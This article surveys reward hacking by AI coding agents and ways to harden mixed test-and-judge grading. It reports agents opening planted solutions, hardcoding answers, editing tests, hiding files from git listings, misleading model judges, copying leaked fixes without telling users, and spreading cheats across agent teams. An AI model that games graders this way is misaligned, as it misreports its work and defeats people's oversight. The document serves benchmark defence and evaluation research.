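| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Trying to obtain such answers or tests | About 20% of attempts on tasks shared with other recent models |
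| Roth and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Opening a planted solution or test file, with no warning | 34.5% of tasks |
| Roth and colleagues | Four current models | Passing tests that contradict the task (ImpossibleBench) | 78–100% of tasks |
| Roth and colleagues | The same four | Hacking on EvilGenie | At most 2% of tasks |
| Rogero, citing Cursor | Claude Opus 4.8 | Retrieving a known solution instead of working one out | 63% of solved SWE-Bench Pro tasks |

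Anthropic's two figures are far apart because most attempts to cheat didn't earn a reward. The lower figure therefore depends on the graders as well as the model, and the same model might cheat successfully more often against weaker graders.

Roth and colleagues put an `admin` folder containing the reference solution and the tests into each of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, then recorded whether the agent opened the files. This detects every use of the planted files without a judge, but it misses other hacks. With a vague request to avoid unintended solutions, the share of tasks on which GPT-5.6 Sol opened the files fell from 34.5% to 15.9%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's share rose from 47.7% to 59.8%. When told not to read the folder, Gemini still opened the files on 16.3% of tasks. GLM-5.2 was given the same instruction and ran scripts from the folder, reasoning that running them wasn't reading them.

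Some of the attempts counted as hacks are less serious. A note in the folder describes the files as reference solutions and tests, but the printed text doesn't forbid opening them. In one attempt without a warning, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, said so in its final report and offered to redo the task without them. Many users would consider that acceptable, but the result couldn't count as the agent's own work in a benchmark.

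Hard tasks seem to encourage gaming. Roth and colleagues found more hacks on tasks that took models longer. According to Rogero, *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found that models that behave well on standard tasks may start hacking on harder versions. Low hacking rates on an old benchmark may therefore mean only that its tasks have become easy. According to the publication Transformer, OpenAI reported a cheating rate of 0.0% for GPT-6 Astra on a test that tempted it to cheat on hard problems. In a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

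Gaming can change a published score more than any choice of weights. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* reports that the estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

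### When agents see each other's cheats

These rates mostly describe agents working alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) tested what happens when agents can see each other's work and the grader's verdicts. Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong expected value in its visible tests, so every correct solution failed a test. The instructions forbade special cases and changes to the tests, and told agents to report any task they couldn't complete as specified.

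When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could open a record of their teammates' code that automatically labeled a submission as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents who saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Even before anyone had submitted anything, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence explaining that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests. When single agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record but not the sentence.

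Rejecting the cheat only partly prevented further cheating. In one experiment, cheating fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a statement that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater. In another, a model reviewed each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated.

Vaid suggests two explanations. An accepted cheat may look like permission, and any visible cheat gives other agents code that passes the test. Seeing the code seems to matter a great deal, because 74 of 84 agents still cheated when Vaid removed the labels but left the code and the sentence about acceptance. In most real tasks an agent can also pass honestly, so cheating might spread less than it did in Vaid's experiment.

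The habit of cheating partly carried over to new work. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of second problems in the same conversation, even with an empty record, compared with 32% for agents that hadn't seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. A teammate's warning worked much better before the grader had accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if it was marked as accepted.

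Vaid also placed agents in networks of 256, where each saw the code of six neighbors without labels. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last.

About four fifths of the 20,111 agents used GPT-5.6 Luna, so the exact rates may not apply to other models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. If agents in a benchmark share a workspace, one false pass can affect many later attempts.

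### Can one grader catch what fools the other?

Vaid's reviewer shows why a mixed grade can help. All 172 cheats passed the visible tests, but a model that read the code rejected 171 of them, even though it was the same model that the cheating agents used. Tests can likewise catch a patch that might fool a judge. A patch for `shelf` may have reassuring comments and a confident report, but the execution test fails if its CSV file splits a title into two columns. To pass both graders, a patch has to produce the right output and look like a reasonable way of producing it, and doing the task is often easier than faking both.

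Averaging the scores removes much of this protection, because an agent can make up for a low score from one grader by focusing on the one that is easier to fool. Suppose the tests and the judge each count for half of the grade, and the pass mark is 0.7. An agent that hardcodes the test answers scores 1.0 on the tests and 0.4 from the judge, so it passes with 0.70. An honest agent that scores 0.6 on the tests and 0.7 from the judge fails with 0.65. Requiring at least 0.6 from each grader would pass the honest agent and fail the cheating one.

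Two graders also provide only one defense if they rely on the same evidence. If an agent edits the tests so that they always pass, the mechanical check gives a false pass. A judge that receives the message "all tests passed" and trusts it will probably also mark the criterion that the export works as met. The judge in sudo L7 is better able to catch this because it also receives the agent's changes and can run the code itself, though it still has to notice the edit.

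An agent can also game a rule by misleading a model that helps set it. FrontierCode sometimes uses a model to adapt tests to an agent's solution. If a misleading comment led that model to treat a missing feature as only a difference in naming, the model might weaken the test to fit. Fixed code would then run the weakened test and record a pass.

An agent can fool both graders without tampering by copying a solution. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the answer was already somewhere in the repository, for example in an earlier change that someone had reverted. Claude Mythos 5.1 used the leaked answer without telling the user 70.1% of the time. Such a patch can pass every test, visible or held-out, and a judge that reads it will find good code, because a competent engineer wrote it. A grader has to look at the transcript to discover where the code came from.

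## How can a mixed grading scheme resist gaming?

An agent that copies a leaked solution has cheated before grading begins, so the defenses have to start while it is still working. Later ones protect the checks, the judge and the stored grade. Heiner and colleagues publish the full list for sudo L7. The table gives the main items in the order in which they affect a submission:

| Stage | Defense in sudo L7 | What it leaves open |
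|---|---|---|
| The agent works | No network except the model's own service; no later repository history | Solutions the model remembers from training |
| The agent stops | Software stops any processes it left running | Files those processes have already changed |
| Capturing the changes | The capture step doesn't trust the repository's git settings | Changes outside the repository |
| Running the checks | The judge gets the output beside the agent's changes | A test edit that the judge overlooks |
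| Judging | The rubric arrives after the agent's turn; tags mark untrusted text | Text that persuades the judge anyway |
| Storing the grade | The grade comes from the judge's own output | A judge that the agent has misled |
| Whole attempt | Tamper flags record suspicious changes | Tampering that nobody thought to list |

### Cutting off the answers

Cursor, which makes a code editor, measured how much access to answers can add to a score. When it sealed the git history and restricted internet access on SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own coding model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Part of the drop may come from losing access to documentation, which agents also read online.

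Network limits matter less when the answers are on the agent's own machine. *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026) examined 178 task packages from three benchmarks to determine which hacks each of six isolation measures would have prevented. Blocking the network would have prevented the hacks in only 2% of the affected packages.

A network filter can also miss traffic that goes through the model provider. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) points out that a provider's service may include web search or file storage, whose connections never reach the benchmark's filter. Heiner and colleagues switch off web search and web fetch for a similar reason.

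### From the last message to the tests

A program that the agent started may still be running when the agent finishes. It could wait for the rubric to appear, or change a file while the tests run. sudo L7 stops such programs before grading, then again after the mechanical checks and after the judge finishes, because running the agent's code can start new ones.

The next step is to find out what the agent changed. Git, the tool that tracks versions of the code, reads a list of files to ignore from the repository itself. An agent could add a new test configuration file and put its name on that list, and an ordinary listing of changes would then omit the file. sudo L7's capture step is built to show such edits anyway.

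The simplest defense against edited tests is to restore the test and build files from a trusted copy before running anything. In the `shelf` task, this discards no legitimate work, because the agent may change only `src/` and `docs/`. But in FrontierCode's warning task, the agent has to register its new tests in a build file, so restoring that file would delete required work. The grader would have to run the agent's tests separately.

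Restoring known test files also leaves in place any new files the agent created. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this gap in SWE-bench in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* A new file can change the reported results if it is a configuration file that the test tool loads automatically. It is safer to start from a clean copy of the project and bring over only the files that belong to the solution.

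### Grading in a clean environment

SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues built, also separates running the tests from judging the results:

1. After the agent's environment stops, software copies the changed files from permitted folders.
2. It adds them to a fresh copy of the original environment.
3. A small program there runs the agent's code on the test inputs and returns the outputs.
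4. A trusted program outside that environment compares the outputs with the expected answers and decides the verdict.

For `shelf`, the fresh environment would receive a catalog and return a CSV file. The trusted program would then check the titles, so printing "all tests passed" would not raise the code's score.

AI agents converted 180 of 202 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, to this design at a median cost of about $10 each. The original graders accepted 230 of 429 attacks on these tasks, while SplitBench accepted none. This result is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers included a conversion only if it rejected the attacks on it.

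In a later, harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 attacked every converted task with access to the grading code but not the expected answers. Of 168 completed attempts, 42 passed without solving the task. Of those 42, 33 exploited weak tests that came with the original task, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself. For example, one task asks for the number of tokens in a dataset, but its test only searches the answer file for the right number, so the model submitted a file containing every number below ten million.

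Zheng and colleagues found the same limit. For each of four kinds of fault, such as exposed answers or grader files that the agent could change, a separate grading environment prevented the exploit in 82–95% of affected packages. No isolation measure helped when a grader treated a crash as a pass or when its criteria didn't capture the task. In one case, an agent submitted a mathematical proof whose source code included a setting that switched off part of the proof checker. The grader rebuilt everything from scratch in isolation and still gave full marks, because the submission itself contained that setting.

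sudo L7 grades inside the agent's own container. This has a practical advantage, since software that the agent installed is still there. Houlamy and colleagues had to leave five tasks out of their comparison of graders because the tests relied on things that copying files doesn't preserve, such as a running server. But it means that the judge works on a machine the agent has controlled. If the agent has altered a system tool, every command the judge runs with that tool may give a false result.

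sudo L7's authors therefore have to anticipate each kind of tampering, and the record of repairing shared environments in this way is poor. Wang and colleagues had one AI agent attack ten benchmarks and another patch them. The patches stopped nearly all the original exploits, but when the attacker tried again, only four benchmarks had cut the share of hackable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench were still wide open. A reasonable compromise for a benchmark like sudo L7 would be to run the mechanical checks on a clean copy and let the judge explore the original container.

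### Protecting the judge and the grade

Everything the agent wrote is evidence for the judge, including code comments, test output and the closing report. Wang and colleagues recommend putting clear markers around this text, removing anything that resembles an instruction, and making the judge answer in a fixed format. sudo L7 uses tags to separate test output from the grading prompt. Its judge also ignores instruction files in the workspace, such as `AGENTS.md`, which it would normally follow because it runs in Codex, a coding agent.

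Tags mark text as untrusted, but they can't force a model to ignore it. Heiner and colleagues don't report how often the model still follows an embedded instruction. A mechanical gate limits the damage, since a persuasive comment can't make a broken build succeed.

Software then takes the grade directly from the judge's output, so a results file the agent wrote in advance has no effect. It also compares the judge program's digital fingerprint with that of the official release.

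The tamper flags cover a modified judge program, altered system packages, a results file that already exists, and git settings that change how edits appear. Another flag marks a starting commit dated after the container started. That date suggests the agent replaced that commit, which could make its edits look like part of the original code. Heiner and colleagues give no detection or false-alarm rates for these flags.

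### What should the agent know about the checks?

Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, measured how much it helps to hide the grading code. Claude Opus 5 tried to pass 102 Terminal-Bench tasks without solving them, and succeeded in these shares of its attempts:

| Grader | Code hidden | Code visible |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% |
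| In a separate environment | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After automated repairs as well | 12.1% | 63.1% |

Hiding the grading code helps a lot, but only until someone publishes it or the agent works it out. Running the checks in a separate environment barely slowed an attacker that could still read them.

Secrecy can also be unfair. An agent should be told every requirement it couldn't reasonably infer, but it doesn't need to see how the grader tests each one. The `shelf` request could require every title to survive export unchanged, without revealing that one test title contains a line break. sudo L7 deliberately leaves requirements unstated, so its hidden criteria are fair only if a good engineer could discover them from the request and the code.

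SplitBench's grading code can be public, and only the hidden test data and the random seed that generates some inputs need to stay secret. This protection fails for old public benchmarks because their answers are already public. Of the 64 successful attacks by attackers with and without the grading code, 12 relied only on such answers.

Agents should also be told which shortcuts will disqualify an attempt. NIST, the US standards institute, counts an unintended solution as cheating even if no instruction forbids it, because the score no longer measures the intended skill. That is a sensible reason to discard the score, but not to call the agent dishonest. NIST also notes that loopholes penalize models that follow the intent of the instructions, so it is unfair to leave loopholes open.

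### Attacking the grader before release

FrontierCode's trials before release also include attempts to cheat. In what Lu and colleagues call a "hack report", the author plays a lazy or adversarial programmer and tries to pass with bad work. Cognition also asks Devin, its coding agent, to find new ways to cheat the rubric. The author's valid but unusual solution is needed to check that the grading hasn't become too strict, because the easiest way to stop every cheat is to accept only the reference solution.

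The author's four solutions of graded quality test whether the rubric separates better work from worse, which one good and one bad solution can't show. The `shelf` rubric would do badly on this test because no solution can score 0.25 or 0.5. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and one that meets all five earns at least 10 of the 13 points, or 0.77. The author could add more non-blocking criteria or give the existing ones more weight.

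An experienced contributor and then a Cognition researcher review the result, and either can send it back. Lu and colleagues don't report how many faults each stage catches. For comparison, a reviewing agent raised problems in 173 of 180 SplitBench conversions, including security problems in 67. The later attacks still exposed two errors that remained after review, one of which was a comment in the grading code that gave away the answer.

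Zeng and colleagues automated the cycle of attack and repair, with one model looking for a hack and another repairing the grader. Each repaired grader has to pass a review, accept solutions already known to be good, and let a fresh agent solve the task without hints. In a simpler version that repaired each grader only once, honest attempts by Claude Opus 5 succeeded 93.8% of the time with these safeguards and 83.0% without them. The graders repaired without safeguards stopped more attacks, apparently in part because they rejected more submissions of every kind.

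### Looking for hacks afterwards

Some hacks will get past all of this, so a benchmark's maintainers also need to examine attempts that passed. Terminal-Bench requires a transcript for every passing attempt on its leaderboard and announced that an AI judge would check them all for reward hacking. A confirmed hack scores zero, but the submitter can challenge the finding. It makes sense to use a separate judge for this because excellent code may still be copied. The announcement doesn't include error rates for the judge.

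In studies that measured detection, the results depended on the evidence available. Gabor and colleagues found that a model judge was highly effective at detecting clear-cut hacks on short contest problems. On longer agent tasks, Zheng and colleagues found that a model given the transcript and the result judged only about 36% of runs correctly, worse than a coin flip. Their full system also records events outside the agent's control, such as which files reached the grader. It identified 50 of 60 hacked runs and wrongly accused 3 of 84 honest ones. It certified none of the hacked runs as clean, but gave no verdict on 18 of the 144 runs. These rates may not hold elsewhere, because the researchers chose tasks where reading the task files alone couldn't show whether a run was hacked.

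Reviewers should read the whole transcript, because in the hacked runs that Zheng and colleagues studied, the first attempt to cheat typically came about 60% of the way through. Houlamy and colleagues argue that a suspicious transcript should prompt a human decision rather than change the verdict automatically, because the agent wrote much of the transcript and could mislead the reviewer. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) provides 517 human-checked transcripts, 249 of them honest, that teams can use to test their own detectors.

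Disagreement between graders is another useful warning sign. If the judge rejects code that passes the tests, the agent may have hardcoded the answers. If the judge approves code that fails them, either the tests are too strict or the judge is too lenient. This signal can be far too noisy, though. If half of an agent's patches pass the tests, a judge with the error rates that Li measured for GPT-6 Sol would disagree with the tests on about 31% of all the patches.

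A more practical approach is to compare the two graders' verdicts on the same requirement, such as whether titles export correctly, or to watch for a sudden rise in disagreement after an agent changes. None of the studies described here measures how many hacks this would catch. It would also miss any hack that fools both graders, as a copied solution would.

Only a random human audit can show how much the alarms miss. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, shows why agreement between judges isn't enough. Its two judges gave the same verdict on 93.6% of runs, but each matched the human label in only 19 of 25 audited cases. *BAITBENCH* describes this as a targeted audit of disagreements, so the result doesn't measure the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

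Suppose 1,000 attempts pass, the alarms flag 40 of them, and reviewers confirm that 30 of those are hacks. The reviewers also read a random 200 of the other 960 and find two more hacks. At that rate, there are about ten hacks among the unflagged attempts, so the alarms caught roughly three quarters of the total. But because the sample contained only two hacks, the true share could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%. A small audit can show that the alarms are missing hacks, but a much larger one is needed to measure how many.

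## What changes when the grade is used to choose or train agents?

An audit like this estimates a grader's errors on an agent that isn't changing. Teams also use grades to pick the best of several attempts and to train the agent itself. Both uses make the grader's errors more harmful, because they favor work that the grader overrates.

### Measuring, selecting and training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models a judge's score as a sum:

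score = true quality + bias + noise

A model judge's bias is a consistent preference, such as one for long comments, while its noise varies at random from one verdict to the next. When a team measures a fixed agent on many tasks, most of the noise cancels out.

A judge's random error doesn't cancel out when the team keeps only the highest-scoring patch. Suppose an agent writes 16 patches for one task. Their true quality averages 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the judge has no bias but adds random noise with the same standard deviation. If both follow a normal distribution, the highest score will average about 0.75, while the patch that earned it will have an average true quality of about 0.62. That is still better than a typical patch, but half of the apparent improvement is the judge's error. Doubling the noise raises the average winning score to about 0.89 and lowers the winner's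 true quality to about 0.58.

Training repeats this selection thousands of times and changes the agent each time. In GRPO, a common training method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the behavior in attempts that score above average becomes more likely. A biased grade pushes the model in the same direction every time, whereas random noise does not. If the judge adds 0.05 for long comments, the agent can gain 0.05 by learning to write them, without writing better code.

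Counting a task as solved when a judge accepts any one of many attempts also gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong answer. Fetanat (2026), in *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score*, generated 128 answers to each of 421 Python problems with both a small model and a version of it trained on a judge's verdicts. About 67% of the trained version's answers weren't valid Python, mostly because of mismatched brackets. With one attempt per problem, the judge scored the trained version 16 points below the original, but with 128 attempts the gap was only 0.7 points. Requiring valid syntax as well as the judge's approval widened that gap to about 31 points. Fetanat couldn't establish what had damaged the answers, so this isn't evidence of gaming, but it does show that a syntax check is worth reporting beside any judged score.

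### Agentic Rubrics

Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, tested whether a rubric can pick the best of 16 patches without running any of them. The work appeared in January 2026 and then at ACL 2026, a conference on computational linguistics. The method has three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 explores the repository for up to 30 turns and writes a rubric. It has no access to the hidden tests, the maintainers' fix or the git history.
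2. GPT-5 reads the task description, the rubric and a patch, and marks each criterion as met or not met.
3. Software computes the weighted share of criteria that each patch meets and picks the patch with the highest score.

The criteria cover the size and location of the change, the requirements in the task, the expected behavior when the code runs, and integrity, such as not weakening the tests. Two open models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, wrote patches for all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The table shows how often the chosen patch passed the benchmark's hidden tests:

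| How the patch was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Most similar to the other patches | 33.2% | 47.6% |
| Results of tests that Claude wrote | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| Most similar to a patch that Claude wrote | 35.0% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5's direct estimate of correctness | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Claude's rubric, scored by GPT-5 | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| A perfect choice | 51.4% | 65.6% |

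The rubric beat the next-best method by 3.5 and 4.0 points. It achieved roughly 60% of the improvement that a perfect choice would bring over a random one. Each figure has a standard error of about 2 points, so the lead over GPT-5's direct estimate is less certain than the lead over chance.

When Claude wrote the rubric from the task description alone, without exploring the repository, the results fell by 4.0 points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. One such rubric required a change to the file that generates some HTML, while the rubric written after exploration named the class and the file. The choice of judge mattered less than the choice of rubric writer. On Qwen3-Coder's patches, replacing GPT-5 with GPT-5 mini as the judge lowered the result from 54.2% to 52.6%, but replacing Claude with Qwen3-32B as the rubric writer lowered it to around 43%.

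Rubric scores agreed fairly well with the hidden tests. A randomly chosen passing patch from Qwen3-32B scored higher than a randomly chosen failing one about 89% of the time.

The rubrics also revealed faults in patches that passed the tests. In one task, Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, crashed when saving a figure with an inset plot. Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash by giving the inset a size of zero, so Matplotlib ignored it when calculating the layout. The patch passed the tests but failed the rubric's requirement that the inset keep its position and size. Another criterion in the same rubric was too strict because it required the fix to set a particular variable before calling a particular function.

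Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 label the objections on 100 tasks to see how common each kind was. Among patches that passed the tests but scored below 0.7, it labeled 54% of the failed criteria as useful, most often because the patch had missed the cause of the bug or an edge case. It labeled the other 46% as having problems, such as dictating one implementation or repeating another criterion. The 54% is a rough estimate because GPT-5 had also applied the rubrics and no person checked its labels.

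Patches chosen using both the rubric and Claude's tests were better than those chosen using either alone. *Rule2DRC* (2026) found a similar benefit when choosing among scripts that check chip designs. With generated tests and a final judge, 58.0% of the chosen scripts were correct, compared with 55.5% without the judge.

### Does selection still help newer agents?

*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applied Agentic Rubrics to newer models with eight attempts per task, and the gains were smaller. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, the chosen patch passed on 62.8% of tasks, compared with 58.6% for a random choice. For Qwen 3.6 27B, it passed on 65.6%, compared with 64.5%. A perfect choice would have reached 76.2% and 78.6%, respectively.

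Ties were a large part of the problem. At least two attempts shared the top score on 57% of Nemotron's tasks and 89% of Qwen's. A rubric written before the attempts are seen may list only criteria that all of them meet. Yao and colleagues' own method, which writes criteria after comparing the attempts and adds more to break ties, reached 67.6% and 71.4%.

A selector that works on one agent's attempts may not work on another's. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict both human feedback and 24 features of an agent's behavior. Using the model to choose among attempts beat random selection by 15.9 points on the tasks where the choice could make a difference. The same approach did no better than chance in Yao and colleagues' comparison, which covered all tasks and newer agents.

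Choosing among whole attempts also requires a separate copy of the environment for each one, which is impractical when the agent works on someone's own computer. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, instead had a second model choose among four or eight actions at every step, before the agent carried one out. This improved accuracy on Terminal-Bench 2.1 by 5–10% but used much more computing. The second model was also the stronger agent in these experiments, so some of the gain may come from its ability to solve the tasks.

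### Training on tests, judges or both

Developers have long had reasons to prefer rules for training. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gao and colleagues that training too long against a learned grader lowers quality as measured by a more trusted grader. By 2025, developers were training coding models such as Qwen3-Coder and GLM-4.5 on execution results. Some recent recipes still do this, and neither *Rufus-Air* (2026) nor *CodeMidas* (2026) uses a judge to reward its coding agent.

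Rules can fail badly if they are too narrow. In *CCrepairBench*, Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to repair C++ code that didn't compile. When the reward depended only on compilation, the share of repairs that compiled rose from 63.9% to 97.0%, but the share that a model judge rated as genuine fixes fell from 49.9% to 0.9%. The model had learned to delete the faulty code, and these deletions made up 96% of the repairs that compiled.

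Sun and colleagues then gave half of the reward if the judge approved the fix and the other half if the approved fix also compiled. Fixes the judge rejected earned nothing. After this training, 81.9% of repairs compiled and the judge rated 70.8% as genuine. The second figure is weaker evidence because the same judge also determined the reward. The compile rate, which is measured independently of the judge, was also higher than the untrained model's.

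Rewards based on static checks have similar problems. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, describes a model that learned to write empty code or comments because it was rewarded only for code quality. In another study the review covers, penalties from static analysis alone made small models write shorter code. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (2026) therefore counts a linter's score only after the code has parsed. But an empty file also parses, so the reward still needs a check that the code does the task.

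*SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) has the clearest comparison of tests alone, a model alone and both together. Its grader is a model trained to predict whether an attempt passes the tests, so it has no rubric. The grader gives each attempt a score from 0 to 1. The combined reward is that score, plus 1 if the tests pass or minus 0.5 if the agent didn't finish, so an attempt that fails the tests never earns more than one that passes.

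On SWE-bench Verified, the agent trained on the combined reward solved 54.8% of tasks, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. It also did best on four other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tests only | Model only | Both | Poorly calibrated model only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Live (Lite) | 20.0% | 20.4% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 33.3% | 33.0% | 35.7% | 21.0% |
| Multi-SWE-bench Mini | 18.5% | 18.8% | 20.0% | 10.0% |
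| Terminal-Bench | 30.0% | 31.3% | 32.5% | 15.0% |

The model's scores let training distinguish between two attempts that both pass or both fail the tests, which test results can't do. Training on the scores alone improved the agent faster at first but leveled off at a lower result than training on scores and test results together, probably because some of the scores were wrong.

The last column shows why scores that work well for selection can be bad for training. That grader was about as good as SWE-RM at picking the best of several attempts, but its scores were poor estimates of the probability that an attempt was correct. Selection only needs the top-scored attempt to be correct, whereas training uses the scores of every attempt.

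Rubrics can also supply a training reward. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses them to reward useful steps during an attempt, since a test result arrives only at the end. Yao and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model on rubric scores for unfinished attempts. It solved 51.6% of tasks on average, compared with 49.7% for a version trained on test results, and used about half as many tokens in training. The rubric and the tests agreed on which of two attempts was better only 60–65% of the time, so two quite different rewards produced similar agents. The rubrics still depended on test results, because a stronger model had written them by comparing earlier attempts that passed and failed. Training on rubrics that a weaker model wrote without those results didn't match training on tests.

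### When the reward rises but quality doesn't

The best evidence on what training does to rubric scores comes from medicine and science rather than code. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on one judge's scores and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the reward kept rising while the panel's score leveled off. Early in training on medical questions, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met. By the end, it rejected 65%.

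A stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept this figure at 15–21%, but the rubric was still a problem. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% without it. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and the trained model wrote longer answers with more false claims. A coding rubric that mostly lists things to add could encourage bloated patches in the same way, although Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this.

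An agent can also learn the wording that a judge scores highly. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving agent whose pass rate for matching the expected reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while its precision in finding defects didn't change.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, predicted which of a judge's errors an agent would find first by multiplying how often the agent already produces a pattern by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Suppose an agent writes 256 answers per training step. If 2% contain pattern A and the judge accepts 60% of those, A earns about three rewards per step. If only 0.5% contain pattern B, B earns about one, even though the judge accepts it 90% of the time. The agent will probably exploit A first.

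This prediction was right in all 12 of the main runs in which exploitation occurred, while the judge's error rate alone identified the right pattern in only 6. Lyu and colleagues used a small model on math problems and planted the patterns in advance, so the method may not work as well for coding agents. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. In a group of eight attempts, a lone accepted answer scores 2.5 standard deviations above the average, but each of six accepted answers scores only 0.5 above it. A single trick that happens to be accepted has a large effect on training when the agent can rarely solve the problem.

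### Rules or judged rewards?

One advantage of rules is that an agent can't change a compiler's result with a comment or a confident report. Rules also take less time to run. The judge in *AgentTune* (2026), a training toolkit for agents that use tools, is meant mainly for final evaluations, because calling it on every training attempt would take a lot of time for little benefit.

The argument for model judges is that static rules cover too little, and an agent in training will find whatever they leave out. The agent that deleted code to make it compile only had to pass a compile check. A judge can detect the deletion, but the agent then learns the judge's mistakes too.

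Combining tests with a model judge seems better than choosing one, provided that a good score from the judge can't make up for failed tests. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, recommends this over a plain weighted sum, and SWE-RM's combined reward works similarly. But a faulty test then does more damage in training than it would in a benchmark, because it trains the agent to avoid correct solutions. The gains so far are also only a few points, and none of these coding studies had people compare the agents' patches before and after training.

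### A separate grader for reporting results

When the grader used to train an agent also scores it, the score partly reflects what the agent has learned about that grader's errors. Final results should therefore come from a different grader, with tasks and tests not used in training.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the training judge and a stronger judge from another model family grade the same answers every 20 steps during training. If one judge is more generous by a constant amount, the two scores will still rise and fall together. But if the training judge's score rises while the other judge's falls, the agent is probably learning to exploit the training judge, and training should stop.

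A grader used for reporting is no longer independent if the team also uses it to decide which version to release. Suppose 20 saved versions of an agent are equally good and chance moves each score by a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest-scoring version will, on average, score about 2.8 points above its true level. The team should use one set of tasks to choose the version and another to report its score.

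Evaluating agents with a different judge from the one used to choose or train them isn't enough if both judges make the same mistakes or use the same incomplete rubric. Li found that three judges all accepted too many failed patches from strong agents. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the decline in quality showed only when the panel judged the answers without the rubric. For code, the final evaluation should include new execution tests and maintainers' reviews of some whole patches.
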